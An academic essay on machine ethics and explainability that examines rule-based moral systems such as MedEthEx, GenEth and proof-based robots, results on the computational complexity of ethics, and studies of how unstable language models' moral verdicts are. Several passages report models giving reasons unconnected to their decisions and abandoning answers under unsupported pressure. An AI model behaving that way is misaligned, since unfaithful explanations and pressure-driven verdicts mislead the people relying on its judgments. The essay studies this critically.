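The doubt about how we could know is harder to remove, and language models may have made it worse. When a person who has behaved badly says "I see, she thought I was laughing at her", we take it as a sign of understanding and expect better conduct next time, because people who say such things usually have the relevant sensitivity. A language model has learned to produce such remarks from people's writing and could produce them whether or not its later decisions will reflect them, so they are weaker evidence when they come from a model. Graff would add that good test results don't solve this problem, because the next case may be unlike any in the test. That standard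 seems too strict to me, since our confidence in other people also rests partly on a long record of their acting as we expected, and a machine could build up such a record too. Besides correct verdicts, the record would have to show that when a model gives a reason for one decision, its decisions in other cases change when that reason is absent and stay the same when only the wording differs.

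## Machines that act on explicit principles

Language models can give reasons that played no part in their decisions, but some older systems are designed so that this cannot happen. Such a system uses an explicit principle to choose an act and cites the same principle when asked to explain it. If people can read the principle, the explanation is intelligible and faithful, and it covers every decision the system makes, as premise 4 of the incompatibility argument requires. These systems come closer than any others to both acting rightly and explaining their decisions, though only in situations their principles cover.

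### MedEthEx

MedEthEx is a program that advises health workers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe its origins in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. They first wrote a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, which added up the pleasure and displeasure that each option would probably bring to everyone affected. The sums were easy, but a machine that followed them would be open to the usual objections to utilitarianism. So they turned to a theory with several duties, like Ross's, and wanted a program to learn from experts' verdicts how to settle the conflicts between duties that Ross had left to judgment.

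MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a whole-number score on three duties, which are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For example, an option scores −2 on avoiding harm if it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation sufficiently and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

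With three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two of autonomy, only 18 cases are possible. The team trained the program on four:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient with a virus refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. The worker should accept, since so little is at stake.
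- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. He is resigned to being an outcast, which his doctor puts down to depression. The worker should try again.

The program also received each case with the options swapped, as an example of a wrong preference. It used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. The rules it looked for set minimum values for the difference between two options' scores on each duty. It learned that one option is preferable to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

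1. It scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy.
2. It scores at most 1 point lower on autonomy, at most 1 lower on avoiding harm and at most 3 lower on doing good.
3. It scores at least 1 point higher on avoiding harm and at most 2 lower on autonomy.
4. It scores at least 3 points higher on doing good and at most 2 lower on autonomy.

The scores for the religious patient are as follows.

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Accept minus try again |
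|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Doing good | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respecting autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

Accepting the refusal leads by 3 points on autonomy, so it meets condition 1. Trying again leads by 4 points on each of the other duties but trails by 3 on autonomy, and no condition lets an option trail by more than 2 on autonomy. MedEthEx therefore advises the worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

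Anderson and colleagues put the four conditions into one sentence. A health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. Under both the sentence and the four conditions, the worker should challenge the refusal in the same seven of the 18 cases and accept it in the other eleven. This is a global explanation that a nurse could memorise, check and apply to the next patient without a computer. Within its tiny domain, MedEthEx is a counterexample to the incompatibility argument.

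The principle is short, but a simpler scheme would not have worked. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted sum. But Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights because such weights could not express how the duties interact, as two of the training cases show. For the program to try again with the cancer patient, the combined weight of harm and benefit must exceed the weight of autonomy. For it to accept the religious patient's refusal, three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the combined weight of harm and benefit. No positive weights satisfy both requirements. Full autonomy works more like a veto than a heavy weight, and a logical rule can express a veto.

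The principle also gave the right answer in the 14 cases outside the training set, but the standard for a right answer was narrow. The team took the correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it believed reflected a general consensus.

A later system, EthEl, used the principle to choose its own actions rather than to give advice. It reminds elderly people to take their medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that someone has refused. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, the overseer gives EthEl information in advance, including when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop. As the hours pass, the scores for harm worsen, until the principle favours a reminder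 or a call to the overseer.

### GenEth and the ethicists

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that builds the list in conversation with an ethicist, for whatever kind of dilemma the ethicist enters. The ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter and gives the right answer. If two cases score the same on every feature but have opposite answers, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then correct an answer, add a feature that distinguishes the cases or score an existing feature in finer degrees.

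GenEth's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The first cases involved collisions, staying in lane and respect for the driver's autonomy. A later case, in which a driver was speeding to hospital with a passenger, added the speed limit and imminent harm to people. Another, with a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, required a wider range of scores for harm. After six cases, GenEth had a principle with five clauses. When the car acts, it can cite the clause that favoured the act and the training case that gave rise to the clause, so a person can judge whether that case is a good analogy for the present one.

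To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with the program. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%. The program had also learned from 60% of these cases, so the test is limited evidence of how well it handles new ones. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had addressed eight years earlier on the assumption of a consensus.

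The driving principle can contradict itself. An option is preferable under one clause if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Steering back satisfies the lane clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the principle ranks each option above the other. None of the six training cases involved a conflict between these two duties.

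Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and expect further cases to refine the principle. One more case would probably fix this fault by adding a condition about harm to the clause about lanes. The fault shows why a readable principle is useful, since in a neural network the same conflict might stay hidden until a test or an accident exposed it. It also gives some support to premise 1, because the fix would make the principle longer. MedEthEx compressed 18 cases into a sentence, whereas GenEth needed five clauses for six cases, and those were still not enough. The room for such conflicts grows quickly with the number of duties. If the difference between two options on each duty can take nine values, from −4 to +4, three duties allow 729 combinations and Ross's seven allow nearly 4.8 million. Most of these may never arise,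 and one clause can cover many of them, so the principle need not grow at the same rate, but nobody has yet shown how fast it does grow.

### Permission by proof

The Andersons' programs learn their principles from verdicts. The logician and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues prefer to have people write the ethical code, and to let a robot act only if it can prove that the code permits the act. They write the code in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation, permission and prohibition. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules of inference, looks for the proof. If it fails to find one, the robot stops and asks a human for guidance.

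Dyoub and colleagues describe a hospital example from Bringsjord's team. Two robots care for two patients, one on life support and one who needs very costly pain medication. The first robot could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the second could delay the medication to save the hospital's resources. The team formalised several candidate codes, from a harsh utilitarian one under which the robots do both to a benevolent one under which they do neither. They then used a prover called Athena to derive what followed from each code, to help decide which one should govern the robots.

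A proof is about as faithful as an explanation can be. The robot acts because it has found the proof, and a person or a second program can check every line. But the proof shows only that the act follows from the code. The harsh code yields a valid proof that the robot may end a patient's life, and a relative who asked why would learn from it only which code the hospital had chosen. A justifying explanation would have to defend the code, and the logic doesn't help with that. The design also doesn't refute premise 1, because the robot keeps to the code in unforeseen situations partly by stopping. When the code has no answer, the human who takes the call has to use judgment.

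### Ranked principles under uncertainty

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) aim to get explanations as a by-product of moral decisions. Their example is a care robot that serves three hospital patients and must sometimes return to its charging station. When a patient calls, the robot is not told how urgent the task is, because patients who could set the priority might always choose the highest. It has only the probability of each task, from fetching water to resuscitation. A robot that only maximised expected benefit might turn away from a dying patient to recharge, so that it would be ready for several emergencies later. Baum and colleagues add explicit principles because they think people who saw this would stop trusting such robots.

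Each principle is a conditional, such as "if the task is urgent, answer the call", and the principles are ranked. If the robot knew everything, it would simply find the highest-ranked principles that apply, discard every option they forbid and choose the most useful of the rest. The explanation would follow from the ranking, for example that the robot answered the call because the task was urgent and urgent tasks rank above recharging. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a roughly similar system, ETHAN, for cases where the rules of civil air navigation conflict. ETHAN takes the course that least violates four ranked principles, which forbid harm to people, animals, the system itself and property.

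The care robot does not know which task it will face, so Baum and colleagues replace the simple procedure with a graph of arguments. For each state of the world compatible with what it knows, and each principle that applies in that state, the robot constructs an argument for the options the principle permits. The argument's strength is the state's probability multiplied by the principle's importance. The robot adds up the strengths for each option, adds the option's expected usefulness and picks the option with the highest total. It stores the graph so that people can later see what led to the decision.

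Suppose the principle about urgent tasks has an importance of 100, the principle about recharging has an importance of 10, and there is a 5% chance that a call is for a resuscitation. Otherwise, the call is for a minor task that the battery is too low for. The case for answering has a strength of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the case for recharging has a strength of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the two options are equally useful, the robot recharges. If its designers had set the importance of urgent tasks at 200, the case for answering would have had a strength of 10, and the robot would have gone to the patient. The ranking is the same in both settings, so only the numbers explain the decision, and a nurse who asked why the figure was 100 would not find the reason in the graph.

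The method of combining the numbers also matters. Baum and colleagues compare two options, one with a moral strength of 18 and a usefulness of 3, and the other with 10 for each. Adding favours the first by 21 to 20, while multiplying favours the second by 100 to 54. They choose to add, but say the question isn't settled.

They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the robot will always attempt a rescue, because a probable minor consideration can outweigh an improbable grave one. They claim instead that its behaviour will always be justifiable, since it always acts on the strongest reasons it has. They report no working system, and they leave for later how to extract a useful explanation from the graph. This is hard because ten unknown yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 possible states, each of which can generate several arguments. The full graph would be faithful, but no patient could follow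 it, and a summary would have to leave most of it out. This problem follows from the incompatibility argument, and uncertainty alone is enough to cause it, even with two short principles.

### What people have built

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for every published system that had ethical behaviour as its main focus and was described in enough detail to implement. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. About half of the proposals use a single type of ethical theory, usually one based on duties or on consequences, and about a quarter combine types. Only two are purely particularist, one of them Guarini's network, and none uses virtue ethics alone. Logical reasoning is the most common technique, and only about a tenth rely purely on learning.

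Almost three quarters of the machines are not specific to any domain, but this does not mean that they can act well in every domain. Over half of the papers offer no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and the field has no benchmarks. Many of the general proposals, like Bringsjord's, can express almost any ethical code because someone else must supply its content. The systems with tested principles, such as MedEthEx, tend to cover far less.

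Only about 35% of the machines explain their output, a low figure for a field that relies so heavily on logic and rules. This suggests that explicit principles make an explanation possible but don't ensure that one is provided. Only 27% process their input automatically. For the rest, someone has to prepare each case by hand. The engineering adviser SIROCCO, for instance, can process a new case only after someone has rewritten it in an "Ethics Transcription Language".

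### Who assigns the scores?

The main weakness of machines that act on explicit principles is that people must first score each case. MedEthEx's principle starts from these scores, so its explanations do too. Before the program can advise anyone, somebody must decide that the religious patient's refusal deserves +2 for autonomy and that the refusal of the man with the facial growth deserves only +1. Both men have settled views that lead them to refuse something most people would want, but the doctor regards the religious patient's view as a conviction and the other man's as a symptom.

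In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the principle's verdict changes when the autonomy score for accepting drops from +2 to +1. If the patient who refuses the antibiotic had joined his religion last month, a doctor might score his refusal at +1, because Anderson and colleagues count values that will probably change over time among the inner constraints on autonomy. MedEthEx would then recommend another attempt to persuade him. If he asked why, the program could truthfully cite its principle, but he would want to know why his faith counted for less than another man's, and the principle doesn't cover that. McDowell would say that the doctor had already made the moral judgment in assigning the scores, before the program started.

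The GenEth test provides some evidence that disagreement arises at this step. Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the rate of agreement just by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features involved. If they are right, the ethicists disagreed less with the principle than with how the stories were translated into features. A machine working outside a laboratory would have to do this translation itself.

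Defenders have a partial answer. MedEthEx users answer questions about the case instead of entering scores themselves, and the program converts their answers into scores by a procedure that draws on ethicists' knowledge, so part of the translation is also open to inspection. Explicit scores also help to locate disputes, since two doctors who argue about +1 and +2 at least know what they disagree about. Anderson and Anderson point out that when ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over which features matter, how far a feature is present or how much it counts. But at least one of the questions has to be something like "Is this fear irrational?", and a person who could answer that reliably would already have much of the judgment that the code was supposed to replace.

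A language model could now read a patient's notes and assign the scores itself, which would remove most of the manual work. The principle would still accurately explain how the machine chose an act from the scores. But nobody could trace how the model arrived at the scores, and that step settles most cases.

Anderson and Anderson also reply that critics expect machine ethics to cover too many cases. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how to treat each other, and that agreement will probably emerge in many of the areas where autonomous machines will work. Where ethicists disagree, they say, machines should not make the decisions. Tolmeijer and colleagues agree that hard dilemmas are rare in many domains, but they object to keeping machines out of the disputed cases because a decision not to act also has moral consequences. Anderson and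 Anderson's reply is reasonable as a plan for engineers, but it does not rebut the incompatibility argument, which concerns a machine that must satisfy a general ethic.

Scoring is easier in a narrow domain partly because some things are left out. EthEl can work from a clock and a doctor's estimates, but none of the inputs that Tolmeijer and colleagues list records why a patient refused medicine. Given the same medicine and estimates, EthEl would report a patient who had thought carefully about refusing as promptly as one confused by illness, and the overseer would have to find out why each had refused.

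## What reliable right action requires

Premise 2 of the incompatibility argument holds that a machine that reliably acts rightly must follow a pattern with no short description. To test this, researchers must first say what counts as reliable. In arithmetic, they can compare a machine's answers with the correct ones. Ethics has no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers instead check whether the machine agrees with human judges, gives the same verdict in cases that differ in no morally relevant way, or does what a stated moral theory requires.

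A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a hospital program assigns ventilators to save the most expected years of life. It conforms perfectly to that theory, and it is consistent because it uses only ages and survival odds, so rewording a patient's notes does not change its decisions. But it fails the test of agreement when it takes a ventilator from a recovering man of 80 and gives it to a woman of 30, which appalls nearly all the staff. The hospital replaces it with a program that has learned from the staff's past verdicts. The new program passes the test of agreement, matching the staff in 95 cases out of 100, but it fails the test of consistency because its answer sometimes changes when a patient's daughter writes the summary instead of a doctor, even though the facts are the same.

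None of the tests is enough alone. Agreement is a poor guide where the judges disagree, as the ethicists who tested GenEth did about refused treatment, and a machine can pass by sharing the judges' prejudice. Conformity to a moral theory is only as reliable a test as the theory itself. A machine can be consistently wrong, and testing for consistency already requires a moral judgment about which differences between cases matter. But inconsistency is the clearest sign of unreliability, because two opposite verdicts on the same case can't both be right. A tester can detect it without knowing which verdict is correct.

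### A short standard and a long calculation

Even if the true moral theory were short, it could be hard for a machine to follow. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, from a decision procedure, the steps an agent takes to choose. "Maximise welfare" is a criterion. Many utilitarians advise people not to use it as a procedure, since people are biased, hurried and short of information, and would do more good by following rules such as "keep your promises". Machines face a similar difficulty, because applying even a two-word criterion may take an enormous amount of calculation.

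*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how large such calculations get. It uses complexity theory, a branch of computer science that measures how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. A problem of size n is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if it grows faster, for instance by doubling with every added item. When the steps double this way, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time.

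One problem Stenseke analyses is choosing the best combination of acts. He supposes that the machine can consult an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan, so it needs no computation to predict the consequences. Imagine that a river is about to flood a hospital and drown 50 patients. The machine can open a floodgate, which would save them all but drown 80 people in a village downstream. It can evacuate the village, but one person would die in the traffic. Or it can send boats, which would rescue 21 patients, but one crew member would die.

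| Plan | Lives saved minus lives lost |
|---|---|
| Open the gate | −30 |
| Evacuate the village | −1 |
| Send boats | +20 |
| Open the gate and send boats | −31 |
| Evacuate and send boats | +19 |
| Evacuate, then open the gate | +49 |
| Evacuate, open the gate and send boats | +48 |

A machine that scored each act separately would send the boats and do nothing else. The best plan combines two acts that are each harmful on their own, so the machine can find it only by evaluating combinations. Three acts make seven plans, and n acts make 2ⁿ − 1. Thirty acts make 1,073,741,823 plans, which would take 34 years to check at one per second. At a billion plans per second, 60 acts would take about 37 years (Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years is an error) and 70 acts about 37,000 years. The order of the acts can matter too, since opening the gate before the evacuation would drown the village.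 Ten acts make 1,023 plans, or 9,864,100 if different orders count as different plans.

If any plan might have any value, no algorithm can avoid checking every plan, because the one it hasn't checked could be the best. In real emergencies, though, most acts usually don't affect each other, and a machine that knew which ones did could consider them in small groups. Stenseke grants that checking every plan is manageable for small problems, since four acts require only 15 questions to the oracle, or 64 if order matters.

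No real machine has an oracle, so it has to estimate consequences, often with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means that nobody has found an efficient algorithm that works for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard in general. If the machine can observe only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it in every case.

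### The cost of duties and virtues

Following a rule seems to take much less computation. A machine can apply "in situation X, do Y" in a single step, but only if someone has stored the right rule for every situation and the machine can recognise X when it occurs. Stenseke considers both conditions immensely hard to satisfy. He also calculates how much computation more general rules require, such as a version of the Golden Rule that permits an act only if it respects the preferences of everyone it affects. With 20 possible acts, 100 people and 50 preferences each, the machine has to make 100,000 checks, which a computer can do easily once it has the preferences, but finding out what 100 people prefer is difficult.

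Rules become intractable when the right conduct for each person depends on what the others do. Suppose a group wants an arrangement that nobody could improve for themselves by changing only their own behaviour, and wants the one with the greatest total welfare. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose total comes close. More calculation doesn't always improve conduct. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the game is repeated and the players know the number of rounds, perfectly calculating players betray each other from the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with too little memory to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

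For virtue ethics, which is about developing a good character, Stenseke concentrates on learning from experience. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to learn a rule:

number of examples = (1 / error rate) × ln(number of candidate rules / chance of failure)

Suppose a machine has a million candidate rules for telling courage from recklessness, and one of them is correct. To be 99% sure of choosing a rule that errs in at most 1% of cases, it needs about 1,840 examples. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% takes ten times as many, and no finite number guarantees perfection. These figures assume that future cases come from the same source as the examples, so they provide no guarantee for situations nobody foresaw, which a general ethic must also cover. Even with enough examples to identify a good rule, finding it among the candidates can be intractable.

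Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that builders must trade the best choice for one they can compute in time. The trade-off is real, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. Most of the results concern the worst case and an exact optimum. A machine might never meet the worst case, and many moral theories don't require the optimum. If it is permissible to save 21 patients when the better plan is hard to find, the flood machine may act rightly by sending the boats. Stenseke mostly sets approximate solutions aside because somebody would have to decide how far from the best is acceptable, and this would vary from case to case. That is a good reason to leave them out of a mathematical analysis, but moral theories have always needed a standard for what is good enough.

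It isn't clear which ethical theory takes the most computation to follow. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found hedonism less complex than consequentialism and duty-based ethics, which were equally complex. Lindner and colleagues later found that a program can check a plan against certain duties in time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check is among problems that most computer scientists believe are harder than any in NP. The conflict is less puzzling given how much the difficulty depends on the definition of a duty. Looking up an act in a list of forbidden ones is quick, but working out what everyone could agree to may be infeasible.

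### Acting on shortcuts

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius use a simulation to compare three programs that make this trade-off differently. The simulated world has ten situations, each with several possible acts valued between −40 and +40. The programs learn an act's value only by trying it.

- ConsExplore tries every act in a situation. After that, whenever the situation comes up again, it compares all the values and takes the best act.
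- ConsExploit repeats an act it has already tried if the result was positive, and otherwise tries a new one.
- ConsExploreDeo explores like ConsExplore, but then stores the best act as a rule for that situation and no longer compares.

Over 300 decisions, ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but chose acts that were satisfactory rather than optimal. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the computation. The simulation makes this saving easy to achieve, because the same ten situations keep coming back and the values never change, so a stored rule can't go out of date. The program also learns by doing every harmful act at least once, which no hospital could allow.

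Suppose someone asks each program why it acted as it did, and each answers that its act had the best result. This explanation is faithful for ConsExplore, which compared the results just before acting. It would often be false for ConsExploit, which may have chosen an act worth +3 without ever discovering one worth +40. ConsExploreDeo's answer would be true only of the past. If the values changed overnight, the program would go on doing what it did before, so the stored rule explains its act today. For any machine that uses shortcuts, citing the short criterion may justify what the machine did, but it doesn't give the cause.

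Yet the amount of computation required doesn't establish premise 2. A long calculation, like Deep Blue's, can have a short description, such as "try every plan and take the best". A shortcut can also have a short description, and "repeat whatever worked before" describes ConsExploit fairly well. But this shortcut sometimes picks the wrong act. Its designers could add exceptions and further shortcuts until the mistakes stopped, but then the description would grow. Or they could go back to the full search, which is easy to describe but may not finish in time. Even if it did finish, a person who heard "I compared a billion plans and this was the best" could understand the explanation but not check it.

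Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a machine that has to act both rightly and quickly. Such a machine may need a great many shortcuts, although nobody has measured how many. Stenseke counts the steps in a calculation, but the incompatibility argument depends on the length of the instructions for it.

### A machine that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, gives a different reason for thinking that machines can't be reliable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Passamonti applies this result to machines that infer their moral principles from data.

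Passamonti's example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone has already decided to strike an air base when a group of civilians gathers beside it, apparently as human shields, so it must reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike by default, without having decided to. Passamonti argues that Turing's proof rules out a "Moral Checking Machine" that could tell beforehand whether the drone will reach a decision. Since nobody can then be certain that the drone will decide in every case, he concludes that it isn't a moral agent.

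Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but engineers can often easily prove that a particular program will. An ordinary layered neural network, for instance, does a fixed number of multiplications for each output and then stops. Passamonti also weakens his case by requiring a moral agent to decide "within the required time constraints". Whether a drone will decide within two seconds is decidable, since anyone can run the program on that input for two seconds. Its designers can also add a timer that calls off the strike if the drone hasn't reached a decision. Passamonti's drone kills the civilians because it is designed to carry on by default.

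A timer guarantees that the machine will do something, but not that it will do the right thing. Calling off the strike might be a terrible mistake if the aircraft on the base were about to bomb a city. The timer is another shortcut, and the faithful explanation of the drone's decision would be that it ran out of time. This is a serious problem for reliability, but it comes from the limits on computation that Stenseke describes, not from the halting problem. It also doesn't matter here that the drone learned its principles from data, because Turing's proof applies equally to hand-written programs, a case that Passamonti leaves for further investigation.

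### How stable language models' verdicts are

A limit on how much language models write can stop them from deliberating for ever, but in practice they may give a different verdict when someone describes the same case differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each post: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither were to blame, or that more information was needed.

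A fifth model then rewrote the posts in 11 ways. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others added a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", or retold the story from another point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all preserved the central conflict. On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. The figures are averages over the four models.

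| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (cases where three identical runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| Sentences meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the developer's standing message | 22.5% |
| No instructions to judge, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial details changed no more of the models' verdicts than chance variation did. Shifts in point of view changed far more. Of all the flips caused by rewriting, 58% moved the narrator from blameless to blameworthy or the reverse. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. In a version that ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three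 of the four blamed him.

Some of these changes are easier to excuse than others. A sentence such as "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, so a model may be right to change its verdict. van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can also subtly alter how responsible people seem, and they adapted the instructions to each format, which may have caused some of the flips. The 55% is probably too high, because another model had to translate free-form advice into a verdict, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. The effect of moving the instructions is the hardest to excuse, because more than a fifth of the verdicts changed even though the story and the instructions were the same.

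Verdicts also flipped more often in the difficult cases. When a model had first blamed the other party, only 8.9% of its verdicts changed after a rewrite, compared with 54% when it had blamed nobody. A machine could therefore be fairly reliable about clear wrongs but unreliable about the ambiguous conflicts people most want advice on.

Models built to reason in writing before they answer were only slightly steadier than ordinary models. Across the four tested, 19.4% of verdicts changed when the format changed. Verdicts agreed across all three formats in 37.9% of cases when the models checked their conclusions in every format, and in 76.2% when they checked in none. Different models tended to check themselves on the same stories, so it is more likely that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement than that checking makes a model less stable.

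*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models can tell good pressure from bad. It gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. It then repeated the questions with a note claiming, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Sometimes the note pointed to the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and sometimes to the other one. The experiment produced 972,000 responses. The results for the most strongly worded notes were as follows.

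| | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral questions, with written reasoning | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral questions, with an instruction to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On factual questions the models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones, but on moral questions they followed both equally. Kim and Flanigan call this "direction-blind" compliance and treat it as a distinct moral failing. But before the models saw any note, they matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, a note should change "right" answers about as often as "wrong" ones, so the chance score alone would lead us to expect equal rates. Kim and Flanigan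 repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, and the rates were still close, but the models could agree with each other without agreeing with the benchmark. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% may mean that converting the questions to a two-option format garbled some of them.

The overall rate of compliance is informative regardless of the benchmark's quality. A note containing no argument reversed more than a third of the moral answers, and written reasoning raised this to about half. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its supposedly right answers without written reasoning and 34.1% with it, although GPT-4o-mini became less compliant. The prompt limited the reasoning to a sentence or two, but removing the limit didn't help. In a follow-up test on appeals to moral authority, GPT-4o complied 56% of the time when it could reason at length, compared with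 about 10% when it didn't reason in writing. Telling the models to judge independently reduced their compliance, but it also made them ignore the helpful notes.

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. A full account of when those models blamed someone would have to mention whether the story was in the first or third person, where the instructions appeared, and whether a note cited an expert. None of these details belongs in an account of right action. A machine that stopped reacting to them would be more reliable and also easier to describe, contrary to what premise 2 suggests.

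## What makes a moral explanation intelligible

Premise 3 of the incompatibility argument holds that humans can follow only short explanations. People do lose track of an explanation if it is long enough, but they usually want to do more with an explanation than follow it. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, says that explanations can help engineers find the fault in a machine's moral capacities, help others work out who is responsible for a bad outcome, and give people back some control over the situation. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, point out that a machine may have to explain its good decisions too. A robot might solve a complicated dilemma perfectly, but people who couldn't repeat the calculation might wrongly conclude that it had acted unethically.

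Suppose Ruth, who is 81, lives at home with a care robot. She falls twice in the bathroom in one week. She tells the robot about the falls and asks it not to tell her son Daniel, because she is afraid he will move her into a care home. The robot tells Daniel that evening, and Ruth wants to know why.

### Four explanations of one disclosure

Ruth may be asking for a causal explanation of what produced the decision or a justifying explanation of why it was right. Either could be local, covering this decision, or global, covering everything the robot does. The table gives all four kinds of explanation for a simple robot whose only moral decision is whether to tell Daniel what Ruth has said.

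| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The second fall raised the robot's estimate of Ruth's risk of serious injury from 15% to 30%, and it tells Daniel when the risk is above 20%. | The robot looks up Ruth's risk of serious injury in a table of accident records. It tells Daniel if the risk is above 20% and otherwise keeps quiet. |
| Justifying | Ruth was in real danger, and Daniel could make the bathroom safer. | A carer should keep a secret unless telling it is the only way to prevent serious harm. |

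Ruth could accept both causal explanations and still reject the justifying ones. She might say that she understood the risk and preferred it to a care home. The justification could also be sound even if it had nothing to do with what caused the warning. If a software fault had sent Daniel a copy of every conversation, he would have received the same warning, and Ruth would have been in the same danger.

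Comparing the two global explanations reveals a flaw in the robot. The principle allows a carer to tell a secret only if nothing else would prevent the harm, but the robot never checks for alternatives, such as offering to order a handrail. A person who heard only the causal explanation might not notice this, and a person who heard only the justifying one would wrongly assume the robot had considered alternatives.

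If a machine has to satisfy a general ethic, premises 1 and 2 would make both global explanations very long, but the local ones could stay short. Premise 3 is therefore an obstacle only for people who need more than a local explanation. Ruth wants to know what she can safely tell the robot tomorrow, so she needs an explanation that covers similar cases as well as this one, but not everything the robot might ever do.

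### True accounts nobody can follow, and clear accounts that are false

Now suppose the robot runs on a neural network trained on records of what human carers did with their patients' secrets. The manufacturer could answer Ruth by giving her all the network's weights and every calculation it made that evening. This explanation would be faithful, but if the network had a billion weights, reading them aloud at one per second would take nearly 32 years.

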